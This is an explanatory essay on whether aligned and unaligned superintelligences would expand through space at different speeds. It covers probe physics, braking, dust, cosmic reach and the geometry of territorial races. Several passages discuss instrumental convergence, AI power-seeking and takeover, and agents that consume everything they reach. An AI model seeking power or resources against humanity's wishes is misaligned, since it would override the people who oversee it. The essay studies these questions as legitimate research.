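# How fast aligned and unaligned superintelligences would expand through space, and the cost of leaving matter unused

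## What would it mean for one superintelligence to expand faster than another?

Several writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence have asked whether an AI with good values would fall behind one with worse values if both spread through space. For example, two such systems might leave the same star, or neighbouring stars, at about the same time, each sending out spacecraft that build more spacecraft from the matter they find. One avoids any planet with life on it and leaves some star systems alone, while the other takes apart everything it reaches. The restrained system might fall behind because being careful takes time, or because it has less material to build with. How much it would lose depends largely on how far the systems have to travel and what each would use the matter for.

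### Superintelligence, alignment and the demand for matter

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He argues for the orthogonality thesis, which says that such skill places almost no limit on an agent's final goals. An extremely intelligent system could, he argues, have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible. This gives rise to the alignment problem, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes roughly as making sure that artificial agents want what people want them to want. An aligned superintelligence pursues what its makers or humanity would endorse on reflection, while an unaligned one is just as capable but has other goals.

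Agents with goals this different could still compete for the same galaxies. Matter and energy can become computers, factories, homes or paperclips, so having more of them helps with most things an agent might want. Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the idea that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, serve a very wide range of final goals, and he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. Philosophers have since narrowed the claim. Tarsney finds it partly right about power, but shows that ranking an agent's options by the power they offer sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals. He argues that the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds biases towards leaving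 less to chance and towards preserving their own desires, but does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a different difficulty, which is that an agent may not seek power even when power would be very useful to it, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one. This objection is strongest when gaining power would mean ruining humanity. Settling lifeless galaxies would not require that, and it would take few of an advanced civilisation's resources. The case for expecting expansion is therefore stronger than the case for expecting a takeover, although it still fails for an agent whose needs are small.

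Discussions of space expansion usually assume von Neumann probes, spacecraft that use local resources to build industry and copies of themselves. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) distinguish the replicator, which does the building, from the rockets and other equipment that carry it. They take 30 grams as a reasonable mass for a replicator and 500 tons as an upper limit, and estimate that the data for its AI and blueprints would weigh no more than a few grams.

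### Four quantities behind one word

"Faster" can refer to how quickly a superintelligence's industry grows at home, how early it launches, how fast its frontier moves, or how much usable matter it ends up with. A superintelligence can lead on one of these measures without leading on the others.

Armstrong and Sandberg model growth at home as a feedback loop. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels, use the power to mine the planet and launch material into orbit, and turn half of that material into more solar collectors. Each batch takes five years to come into service. Under these assumptions, the machines would dismantle Mercury in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four. A rival with less efficient machines would reach the same point later, but because growth is exponential, the delay would be short by astronomical standards.

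The earliest launch also doesn't guarantee the earliest arrival. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) gives an example in which one group spends most of a solar system's resources on a dash to a target 200 light years away, travelling at 0.83 of the speed of light and arriving after 240 years. A weaker group can manage only 0.55 of light speed and would need 361 years if it left at once. If it first settles nearby space and gathers resources there before making its dash, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it must gather for at least 7 years to have enough energy, but no more than 40, because even light needs 200 years for the trip. Sandberg adds that the stronger group has made a serious mistake, since it could have harvested the same nearby resources itself.

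The frontier is the outer edge of the region an expander has settled, and it can move much more slowly than the probes do. Suppose probes cruise at half the speed of light and stop at each destination for 40 years, the time Sandberg cites for putting a new system's resources to use. If stops are 10 light years apart, each 20-year trip is followed by 40 years of building, so the frontier advances at only a sixth of light speed. If stops are a million light years apart, the same 40 years slow the frontier by about one part in 50,000. Comparisons between expanders therefore use the speed penalty, ε, the fraction by which one frontier is slower than the other.

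Expanders can also be compared by what remains in their territory at the end, which may include galaxies already burned for fuel and living worlds they have chosen never to touch. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling, so a given store of energy could support far more computation in the distant future. Sandberg estimates that using resources too early could reduce what they yield by a factor of 10³⁰. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, treats gains of this size as an upper bound, since hardware may never work reliably at such low temperatures, and notes that other researchers have questioned the whole approach. Even a small part of that factor would let a patient agent get more out of a few galaxies than a hasty one got out of many.

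### The reachable universe

Space between distant galaxies is expanding, and in the standard cosmological model the expansion is accelerating, so nothing launched today can ever get beyond a certain distance. Ord puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, measured on today's scale, and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it. He calls this region the affectable universe, since a light signal sent now could eventually reach any part of it. The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that probes launched now could reach. If the probes travel at a constant fraction of light speed, its radius is proportional to that fraction, and its volume to the fraction's cube. Probes that average a tenth of light speed can therefore reach about a thousandth of the matter in the affectable universe.

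An expander with no competitor loses little by expanding slightly slower. If its frontier moves 1% slower, it still encloses about 97% of the volume, because 0.99 cubed is about 0.97.

A small difference in speed matters more when two expanders race for the same galaxies. If whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and both expanders leave the same star on the same day, the slower one gets nothing, however small the difference. Sandberg reaches the same result for two groups with unequal resources, because the richer group sends the same probes to the same targets and uses its surplus to make them faster.

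If the two start a distance D apart, the slower expander keeps some territory on its own side. It stays ahead in the direction facing away from its rival until the faster frontier has made up the initial gap, at a distance of about D/ε, where ε is the fractional speed penalty. With a gap of 10 light years and a penalty of 1%, the faster expander surrounds the slower one at about 1,000 light years, roughly a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way. With a penalty of one part in a trillion, it would have to travel 10 trillion light years to do so, some 600 times farther than either side can reach, so the slower expander would lose little territory.

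The dividing line, for frontiers close to light speed, is a penalty of about six parts in 10 billion. Below it, the slower side's share of the reachable volume is approximately

½ − ⅜ × (εR/D),

where R is the radius of the reachable universe. A penalty of one in a trillion leaves it with 49.9%. At the dividing line it has an eighth, and beyond that its share falls with the cube of the penalty. These figures are elementary geometry rather than a published result. They assume simultaneous launches, constant speeds and evenly spread matter.

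A head start works much like a gap between the stars. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a speed advantage of about one part in a billion makes up for a one-year delay. Over the full 16.5 billion light years, the same advantage makes up for at most about 16 years. An expander that launched 31 years late, the time it takes to dismantle Mercury, could therefore catch up at the far edge if its frontier moved two parts in a billion faster. Differences this small may not matter much in practice. Sandberg points out that once both sides reach the limits of speed, the outcome depends on whose probes happen to fail on the way.

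All of this depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. Ord reports that measurements of dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, agree with the standard model to within about 10%, and that moderate departures from the model would still leave only a finite number of galaxies in reach. If the acceleration were weak enough or illusory, there would be no limit to how far an expander could reach, and any speed penalty would eventually let the faster expander surround the slower one.

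The same expansion limits what an expander can know about its own outposts. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the affectable radius as a single limit on the outward journey and the signal home combined. At a net expansion speed of 26% of light speed, outposts in half of the final volume are too far away ever to signal the home galaxy. By the same reasoning, the figure is seven-eighths for a frontier moving at nearly the speed of light. The expander would never learn whether its most distant probes had followed their instructions, so if it cares how its outposts behave, it has reason to check its designs thoroughly before launch.

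### The agents, and why alignment is not restraint

Joe Carlsmith, in the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, compares three kinds of competitor. A utilitarian gathers resources to create good lives. It can stand for any agent that wants flourishing, though some such agents might care about more than the total amount of it. A paperclip maximiser has a goal no human shares, but it also needs matter later, so it has the same reason to avoid waste as it expands. What Carlsmith calls a locust values only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. It has no later use for what it takes, and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Carlsmith offers the locust as an illustration and leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

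A fourth agent does not expand at all. The agent that counts the sand grains on Boracay might be one, if it needed nothing beyond the solar system to finish its count and protect the result. But even an agent with no use for distant matter might expand. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation with no wish to exploit the universe might still fill it with "police probes", so that no breakaway group or rival could take it. Such a civilisation would expand fast and leave almost everything behind its frontier untouched.

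None of these descriptions corresponds neatly to being aligned or unaligned. If humanity decided on reflection that every star system should be filled with happy people, a perfectly aligned AI would carry this out and leave very little untouched. An unaligned AI could be thrifty, like the paperclip maximiser, or it might spare more worlds than its makers wanted because its training had accidentally given it a preference for undisturbed planets.

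Carlsmith makes a related distinction between the difficulty of pointing an AI at a goal and the handicaps that the goal itself may bring. Even with the technical problem solved, an agent may refuse to lie or steal, have frail biological humans to protect, or stop to reflect when a rival would continue. It may also spend resources on preventing value drift, the gradual change of its goals. An aligned agent seems more likely to have most of these handicaps, but an unaligned one may have them too. Bostrom argues that almost any agent has a reason to keep its final goals intact. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would have a reason to stop its distant probes from losing interest in paperclips. Any effect of alignment on expansion speed therefore has to come through differences in patience, caution, moral constraints and the use of resources.

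### Standing assumptions

Calculations about such races usually start from Sandberg's premises that nothing travels faster than light, that the universe follows the standard model of accelerating expansion, and that the competitors have mature technology. If something could travel faster than light, he notes, the resulting time-travel effects would make it unclear what arriving "as early as possible" meant. Mature technology means that the competitors can perform and automate any process found in nature and can freely convert mass into energy. This removes differences in skill, so any gap between two expanders has to come from their goals, resources or starting positions.

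Sandberg also assumes that nobody can gain by seizing what another has claimed. A defender that can turn matter into energy can destroy its resources before an invader takes them, so the invader would lose more than it gained unless it wanted something other than resources. This assumption is much less secure than the limit on speed, because it is a guess about how hypothetical civilisations would fight.

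Ord's limits describe what a civilisation could achieve in an otherwise lifeless universe. He expects that discovering life elsewhere could change a civilisation's ambitions. One that had meant to bring life to a barren universe might turn to exploration and stewardship if it found simple organisms everywhere. In a barren universe, an expander that had promised to spare living worlds would have little to leave untouched beyond the Earth.

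## How fast can probes travel, and what does extra speed cost?

Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft humans have launched, is moving at 17 kilometres per second, about 0.006% of the speed of light. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, calculates that reaching even the nearest star within 50 years would take about 1,500 times that speed. Probes bound for other galaxies would have to go faster. Known physics allows such speeds, and anyone who controlled a star would have plenty of energy to reach them. Stopping at the destination and surviving the dust on the way are harder problems, and they limit a probe's speed more than energy does.

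### Reaching every galaxy from one star

Armstrong and Sandberg try to show that a civilisation with a single star could send probes to every galaxy within reach. In their plan, the power comes from a swarm of solar collectors that machines build out of Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would make a layer equivalent to half a millimetre of iron. They expect to use much thinner mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines, and assume the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts into useful power.

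A fixed launcher accelerates the probes, so they carry no fuel for the launch. This takes far less energy than a rocket, which has to accelerate all the fuel it has yet to burn. The launcher could be a laser, a particle beam or a coilgun, which pulls the probe along a barrel with magnetic coils. Coilguns could in theory approach 100% efficiency, but the paper assumes 50%.

At the far end there is no launcher, so each probe has to stop itself. The relativistic rocket equation gives the launch mass m₀ that will bring a final mass m₁ to rest from speed v:

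m₀ = m₁ × exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)]

Here u is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust, and artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, grows without limit as v approaches c. The final mass is that of a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg base this figure partly on living things: a one-gram acorn is a solar-powered machine that builds a large structure and makes more acorns. Stopping the replicator from 0.5c with a nuclear fission rocket takes a probe of about 35 tonnes. A fusion rocket stopping from 0.8c needs 15 tonnes, and an antimatter rocket stopping from 0.99c needs only 5 kilograms. A fission rocket that could stop from 0.99c would outweigh Jupiter. A fourth design weighs 1 kilogram, has no main rocket, and relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down.

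Dust will destroy some probes, so the plan is to send two to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 0.99c. The last two columns show how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to the launch.

| Launch speed and brake | Galaxies in reach | Probes | Time, 30-gram replicator | Time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c, fission | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
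| 0.8c, fusion | 762 million | 1.52 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 0.99c, antimatter | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| 0.99c, no rocket | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The fusion launch takes longest because fusion probes are much heavier than antimatter probes. After arriving, each replicator would build its own swarm and launch probes at the surrounding stars, so two or three generations could reach nearly every star.

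These counts include only bright galaxies, which is one reason 4.13 billion is so far below the 20 billion that Ord says light could reach. The other reason is that the probes accelerate once and then coast, so cosmic expansion gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass.

### The trouble with braking

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable parts of their design. Efficiency matters so much because it affects exhaust speed, and the amount of fuel a probe needs depends exponentially on exhaust speed. They give their fusion rocket an exhaust speed of 0.084c, and Sandberg later used 0.119c. The engineering studies that Bailer-Jones reviews give lower exhaust speeds. A direct fusion drive might reach 0.05c. Project Daedalus, a 1970s design for a 50,000-tonne starship, would have reached 0.033c, and it needed fuel pellets that each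 released 10,000 times more energy than laser fusion has so far achieved.

The table below applies the rocket equation to each of these figures for a 30-gram replicator stopping from 0.8c. The last column scales the six-hour launch to match. Only the second row is a published result.

| Exhaust speed | Where the figure comes from | Launch mass of one probe | Time to power the whole launch |
|---|---|---|---|
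| 0.119c | Sandberg | 307 kilograms | 7 minutes |
| 0.084c | Armstrong and Sandberg | 13.6 tonnes | 5.4 hours |
| 0.05c | Bailer-Jones, direct fusion drive | 105,000 tonnes | 5 years |
| 0.033c | Bailer-Jones, Daedalus | 8.6 billion tonnes | 390,000 years |

Even 390,000 years is short compared with a journey of billions of years, though it would be a severe disadvantage against a neighbour with a better engine. An expander with only the worst engine would do better to travel more slowly. A 500-tonne probe using the Daedalus exhaust could bring the same replicator to a stop from 0.5c.

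The 30 grams must also include whatever remains of the engine when the probe stops. The 2013 design deals with this by feeding the rocket's own structure into the exhaust as it slows. It is unclear whether a fusion engine weighing only a few grams could work. Bailer-Jones describes a fission design whose engine alone weighs 110 tonnes. If the smallest workable engine and replicator together weighed 500 tonnes, every mass in the table would be about 17 million times larger, and the launch in the bottom row would require more than six trillion years of sunlight. The expander would then have to settle space in stages or aim at fewer targets. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that sending probes to clusters or superclusters of galaxies, and spreading out from there, could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

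Probes could also brake with magnetic or electric sails. A magnetic sail runs a current through a superconducting loop, creating a field that drags against charged particles in space. An electric sail does this with a grid of charged wires. Bailer-Jones reports that both could slow a craft significantly, but they would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, even if made from materials lighter than any now available. That is too heavy for a probe weighing a few kilograms, but a 15-tonne probe might carry one and need much less fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg left such sails out to keep their assumptions conservative, so the newer engineering work weakens the case for their lightest probes more than for their heavy ones.

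### The price of the last one per cent

Suppose an expander has a stock of matter with mass R and can turn any of it into energy. It makes a fraction f of the stock into probes and uses the rest to launch them. Sandberg finds the top speed by setting the probes' kinetic energy equal to the energy available:

(γ − 1) × f × R × c² = (1 − f) × R × c²

R and c² cancel, leaving γ = 1/f, so v = c√(1 − f²). An expander that uses half its stock for energy reaches 0.87c. Using 90% gives 0.995c, and using 99% gives 0.99995c. Faster fleets are smaller because less matter is left to make probes.

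Increasing a probe's speed by 0.9%, from 0.99c to 0.999c, raises its Lorentz factor (γ) from 7.1 to 22.4 and multiplies its kinetic energy per kilogram by 3.5. Over a million light years, the faster probe arrives about 9,000 years earlier. Going from 0.999c to 0.9999c multiplies the energy by another 3.3 and saves only about 900 more years.

Braking further increases the energy needed for extra speed, because a faster probe needs more fuel to stop, and the launcher has to accelerate that fuel too. A perfect photon rocket, which turns all its fuel into a beam of light, would have to be 3.2 times as heavy at launch to stop from 0.999c as from 0.99c. The energy per probe would be about 11 times as high, or about 27 times as high with the antimatter engine in the 2013 design.

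An expander with no competitor would gain less than 3% in volume by going from 0.99c to 0.999c, even if its probes could hold their speed. In a race between neighbours 10 light years apart, the slower side starts to lose most of its territory once it is slower by more than about six parts in 10 billion. To be sure of staying within that margin of any possible rival, a probe would need a γ of about 29,000 and about 4,700 times the kinetic energy it has at 0.99c, not counting fuel for braking. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a solid object can survive such a speed.

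Launchers also lose energy. *Cost-Optimal Laser-Accelerated Lightsails* (Parkin 2022) derives the minimum energy a laser must emit to bring a reflective sail to a given speed. For a perfect mirror that catches all the light, the formula implies that the sail ends up with 42% of the emitted energy at 0.5c, 67% at 0.8c and 93% at 0.99c. A simple laser launch therefore cannot reach the assumed 50% efficiency at 0.5c, but could in principle do so above 0.6c.

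Keeping the light on the sail is difficult, however. *Relativistic Spacecraft Propelled by Directed Energy* (2017) explains that near light speed each photon passes on more of its energy, but the light takes so long to catch up that much of the laser's output goes into filling a lengthening column behind the sail. All of that light has to stay focused until it arrives. Bailer-Jones estimates that pushing a 10-gram sail to just 0.085c would take a 100-gigawatt laser and a telescope array about a kilometre wide. A mature expander would have more than enough power, though. The heaviest ship in one of Parkin's design families, a 100,000-tonne vessel travelling at 0.07c, needs a 380-petawatt laser, and the Mercury swarm would supply about 300 million times that power.

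### Dust, gas and heat

A grain of dust too small to see can destroy a probe at these speeds. Sandberg assumes that a probe survives an impact if the energy is less than it would take to break every chemical bond in the probe, which for diamond is 66 megajoules per kilogram. The highest safe speed is then given by

γ = 1 + km/(m_dust c²)

where k is that binding energy per kilogram, m is the mass of the probe and m_dust is the mass of the grain. As a plausible hazard, he takes a grain of 2.5 micrograms, roughly a tenth of a millimetre across. By this rule a 30-gram probe could meet one safely only below 0.13c. A 5-kilogram probe could travel at 0.91c, and a 15-tonne probe would be safe up to a γ of about 4,400. The rule flatters the heavy probes, because a real impact would concentrate its damage in a narrow cone, and one hole through the engine might be enough.

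Armstrong and Sandberg handle dust with spare probes. They assume that a probe can repair damage up to the force of a grenade, about 800 kilojoules, and that anything larger destroys it. At 0.99c, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram carries that much energy. The number of probes to launch so that one can be expected to arrive is

N = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A the probe's frontal area and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. For the most distant galaxies this comes to 31, which they round up to 40. If there were ten times as many large grains, the same formula would call for about 7 × 10¹⁴ probes per galaxy.

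In the calculation, every probe has a frontal area of one square centimetre. A 5-kilogram probe as dense as water would then be 50 metres long. A 15-tonne probe of the same density would be 150 kilometres long, and a 35-tonne probe of solid uranium would be 18 kilometres long. According to the paper, the probe would be packed this tightly only while coasting and would unfold to brake, but it is hard to see how anyone would build the heavier ones this narrow. They would have to be wider, so they would hit far more dust and need to survive it, which Sandberg's later rule suggests they might.

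Dust is much denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies. Sandberg's total density for interstellar dust is about 600 million times the figure Armstrong and Sandberg use for large grains between galaxies. If interstellar grains had the same mix of sizes as intergalactic ones, an unshielded probe at 0.99c would hit a dangerous grain about every six light years. Standard models put nearly all interstellar dust in grains far too small to be dangerous, though Sandberg notes evidence that large grains may be more common than those models allow. In their 2013 paper, Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that launching straight from the Sun may not work, and propose staging points roughly 10,000 light years outside the galaxy.

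Detailed studies of dust damage cover much slower trips. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) modelled speeds from 0.05c to 0.5c and found that dust would wear away about half a millimetre of a spacecraft's surface on the way to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) estimates that a thin probe flying edge-on at the same speed would hit a grain every 3.2 seconds. Each impact would release about 0.04 joules, too little to threaten the whole craft, but would leave a crater or hole roughly the size of the grain. At 0.99c the same grain would release about 12 joules.

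Extending the half-millimetre result to 10,000 light years gives a little over a metre of lost material, or about a quarter of a kilogram of graphite for a probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre. The 5-kilogram antimatter probe could spare that much. But if erosion grew in proportion to impact energy, the loss at 0.99c would be around 75 kilograms, 15 times the probe's entire mass. Nobody has shown how erosion scales at such speeds, so the 5-kilogram figure depends on a guess about how much material the probe would lose.

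Interstellar gas hits a fast probe like a beam of high-energy protons and heats its front surface. Sandberg puts the heating at 46 kilowatts per square metre at γ = 2 and 150 kilowatts per square metre at γ = 3. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, or 0.997c. A cylinder a metre long with a front of one square centimetre has more surface to radiate from relative to its front, and could go up to γ = 96 before reaching that temperature.

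Gangwar (2026), in *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium*, likewise finds that gas would heat a large probe severely while barely slowing it, and recommends needle shapes or magnetic deflection. He also argues that no passive material could withstand the heat on a sphere 10 metres in radius at 0.99c, but heat alone would not destroy the sphere. His published figure of 36.4 megawatts matches a speed of 0.9c, and his formula gives about 460 megawatts at 0.99c. That is 1.5 megawatts per square metre of frontal area, which a black surface could radiate away at roughly 2,250 kelvin, well below the melting point of 4,000 kelvin that Hoang and colleagues list for graphite. The protons would also damage the sphere's interior.

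The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, sets a higher speed limit. Sandberg puts it at a γ of around 100 million, where collisions with this radiation start to create new particles and the drag becomes significant. Dust would probably stop a probe long before it reached that speed. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, calculate that a 10⁻¹⁴-gram grain would then hit with the energy of more than 20 kilograms of TNT.

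### Stopping on the way

Cosmic expansion slows a coasting probe, so a probe can get farther by stopping to build a new launcher and setting off again. Sandberg reports calculations by Armstrong that compare the two methods. A probe launched once at 0.5c can get about 4.0 billion light years from home. If it stops every billion years, it can get 7.5 billion light years away and reach more than six times the volume. A probe launched once at 0.8c can get only slightly farther than that, and its launch takes more than four times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as each launch at 0.5c. Stops extend the range of a 0.8c probe by 60%. At 0.99c, even continual re-acceleration would add only about 14%.

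The stops take little time or material, because each one only has to launch a single probe, plus enough spares to cover losses on the next leg. Sandberg suggests the stops might be about 330 million light years apart, roughly the width of the great voids between galaxies. Simulations in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* indicate that the frontier advances at a roughly constant speed if every newly settled galaxy launches probes at all the galaxies within a fixed range.

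Travelling in short legs also solves much of the dust problem. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that ten times as much large dust would make it difficult even to leave the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies around the Milky Way. But by their formula, a 0.99c probe would still travel 380 million light years on average between dangerous impacts. An expander that stopped every 330 million light years would lose a little over half its probes on each leg, and a few spare probes would make up for that. It would need the 7 × 10¹⁴ probes only if it flew to the farthest galaxies without stopping.

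### Harvesting before a long dash

An expander can also gather fuel before setting out. In Sandberg's 200-light-year race, the weaker group does this and arrives in 214 years, while the stronger group leaves at once and takes 240. The amount of fuel gathered grows with the cube of the time spent gathering, because the group's settlements fill an expanding sphere. Sandberg assumes 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources per cubic light year and a local expansion speed of 0.55c. His figures imply that the best time to leave is after about 12 years, when the sphere has a radius of nearly 7 light years and holds the resources of five or six solar systems.

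The model assumes the group can use those resources as soon as it reaches them. Sandberg points out that a long delay would undermine the strategy. Adding the 40 years he allows elsewhere for putting a new system to use raises the total from 214 to 254 years, and the weaker group loses. Even with that delay, harvesting would let it win at distances beyond about 275 light years.

The same geometry means that extra speed uses little matter compared with the territory it opens up. The energy for a launch is proportional to γ − 1, and the matter that supplies it fills a sphere, so the sphere's radius grows only as the cube root of the energy. Sandberg calculates that a launch at γ = 100 million would need a sphere only 464 times wider than one at γ = 2. If the slower launch used up an entire solar system, the faster one would use about 100 million of them, which lie within 1,800 light years at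 the local density of stars he uses. That is one part in 100 trillion of the 10²² stars within reach.

This calculation holds the mass of each probe fixed. A probe that carried its own photon rocket to brake from that speed would be enormously heavier at launch, and the expander would have to harvest roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ solar systems, the number of stars in 20,000 galaxies like ours. No one could collect that much around a single launch site in any reasonable time. It is still only about one in two million of the stars an expander can reach, so Sandberg's conclusion that speed by itself uses a tiny share of reachable resources still holds. Sending ever more probes to improve the odds of winning a race at the speed limit could use far more.

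Sandberg calculates how much probe mass a single solar system could send to each star if all its mass were available for building and launching probes at γ = 3.7. He gives 5.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms for each of 10¹⁰ stars in the galaxy, 5.4 × 10¹⁴ kilograms for each of 10¹⁵ stars in a supercluster, and 5.4 × 10⁶ kilograms for each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. The last figure should be 5.4 × 10⁷ kilograms, since the total mass is the same in each case. His γ is also too high. It comes from a plan in which probes to nearer stars travel more slowly so that all of them arrive together, and his energy formula for that plan gives 2.4. With both corrections, the solar system could send about 8.5 × 10⁷ kilograms (85,000 tonnes) to each star in the reachable universe.

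Even the 54,000 tonnes available per star at γ = 3.7 would be enough for about 15 of the 500-ton replicators, each with a perfect photon rocket to stop it, whereas the printed figure would be enough for one. The choice of braking engine matters much more than either error. With the fusion engine from the 2013 paper, stopping a single 30-gram replicator from that speed would take a probe of about 490,000 tonnes, nine times the mass available per star.

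## Do goals other than growth slow an expansion down?

A probe's launch mass depends on what has to arrive at the destination, so anything an expander sends for the sake of its values makes the probe slower or requires more energy. In a blog post of 17 September 2012, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Carl Shulman argued that this effect is close to zero, and that an expander with good values would be almost exactly as competitive as one that cared only about growth.

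### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman imagines two advanced civilisations that start spreading from nearby stars at about the same time, with nobody else in reach. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into many people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to extend their territory as fast as possible, and produce either little welfare or more misery than happiness. If the Locusts were bound to take almost everything, people who care about welfare could do little about the far future. An even split without waste would be half as good, by Eudaimonian standards, as the Eudaimonians having the universe to themselves.

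Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can get close to that even split by behaving like Locusts until they have reached the most distant galaxies. Each new colony first builds and launches more probes, and turns to welfare only when it is too far behind the frontier to help. The last colonies have no frontier left to supply, so they can start on welfare at once.

The economist Robin Hanson accepted this in a comment under the post, but added that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader suggested that Locusts would pull ahead by making more probes while the Eudaimonians made people happy, but that would only happen if the Eudaimonians switched too early.

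A probe's software could describe what the settlers should eventually build, or it could tell them to obey orders sent later from home. Sending orders later would let the home civilisation launch probes before working out its ethics, but it would have to do that work before its most distant outposts passed out of reach of its signals.

By a rough calculation, orders sent more than about 165 million years after the probes would never reach the outermost settlements. A light signal sent today could travel 16.5 billion light years, and a frontier expanding at a steady 0.99c would cover 1% less, a gap of about 165 million light years. Each year of delay shortens the signal's range by about a light year. The settlers would also need a way to recognise orders forged by a rival.

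Some goals give an expander less reason to go far. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why advanced civilisations might lie dormant, notes that if value comes from knowledge shared across a whole civilisation, expanding far beyond a galactic supercluster is much less useful, because distant regions lose contact with each other. If what matters is the happiness or beauty of each place, distant galaxies are still worth having. An expander that valued shared knowledge would end up with less territory because it wanted less, even if its probes were just as fast.

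### What an instruction weighs

Shulman reasons that a probe already needs an AI, star maps and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data. Instructions for what to do later might add a billionth to that. Engines, shielding and machinery could weigh far more than the data, so he suggests that the instructions might slow a probe by about one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts over 10 billion light years.

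Armstrong and Sandberg's probe design offers a way to check this guess. If launch energy is fixed, increasing a probe's mass by a small fraction μ lowers its speed by the fraction

ε = μ / [γ(γ + 1)]

The speed a probe loses to added mass follows from the formula for kinetic energy. The same result holds for a probe with a braking rocket, because the fuel grows in proportion to the load. At 0.5c, the percentage loss in speed is 40% of the percentage increase in mass, and at 0.99c it is less than 2%. If the data weighs 3 grams in a 30-gram replicator, a billionth of the data weighs 3 nanograms, or one part in 10 billion of the replicator. At 0.99c, that much added mass would slow the probe by 1.7 parts in a trillion, which is close to Shulman's figure.

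The expander could also keep its speed by using slightly more energy. The extra 3 nanograms in each replicator would lengthen the 2.3-hour antimatter launch in the 2013 plan by less than a microsecond.

The Locusts could also wait another microsecond and use the energy to go faster. Both sides would then keep adding energy until something other than energy limited their speed. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) assumes that such a limit exists and that it gives all ambitious civilisations much the same practical top speed. In that case, the instructions would barely slow an expansion down.

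### The race between neighbours

How much a given penalty matters depends on how far apart the rivals start. The calculation below gives the shape of the border in static space when both sides launch at the same time from points a distance D apart. It is elementary geometry and does not come from Shulman's post.

The slower side moves at (1 − ε) times its rival's speed, so it wins every point whose distance from its own home is less than (1 − ε) times the distance from the rival's. These points fill a ball of radius

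(1 − ε)D / [1 − (1 − ε)²] ≈ D/(2ε)

The slower side's home lies near one edge of the ball, about D/2 from the border with its rival.

With a gap of 10 light years and a penalty of one part in a trillion, the ball's radius is 5 trillion light years. Only a small piece of its surface crosses the region that either side can reach, and that piece is almost flat, so the split is nearly even. In an endless universe, the Locusts would take everything outside the ball. Shulman guessed that the Eudaimonians might then keep much of a sphere billions of light years across, but by the formula they would keep a sphere 10 trillion light years across.

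The same geometry shows how much cargo carrying a side's values could weigh. The table gives the speed penalty at which the faster side only just surrounds its rival within the affectable universe, leaving the rival an eighth of the volume. The last column gives the extra mass that would slow a 30-gram replicator by that much from 0.99c, with launch energy fixed.

| Starting gap | Penalty that leaves the slower side an eighth | Equivalent extra mass |
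|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 6 parts in 10 billion | 1 microgram |
| 50,000 light years, half the width of the Milky Way | 3 parts in a million | 5 milligrams |
| 2.5 million light years, the distance to the Andromeda galaxy | 1.5 parts in 10,000 | 0.26 grams |

Three nanograms of instructions fit easily within even the smallest of these limits, but a gram of frozen embryos would exceed all of them unless the expander used extra energy to compensate. Shulman's conclusion is therefore much more likely to hold for values that a probe can carry as data than for values that require physical cargo.

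### Two rivals from one star

When rivals leave the same star on the same day, the faster one arrives first everywhere. If the other's probes are slower by one part in a trillion, its lead after 10 billion light years would be about four days. Cosmic expansion increases the lead to about ten days, because the last part of the journey keeps growing while the slower probe crosses it.

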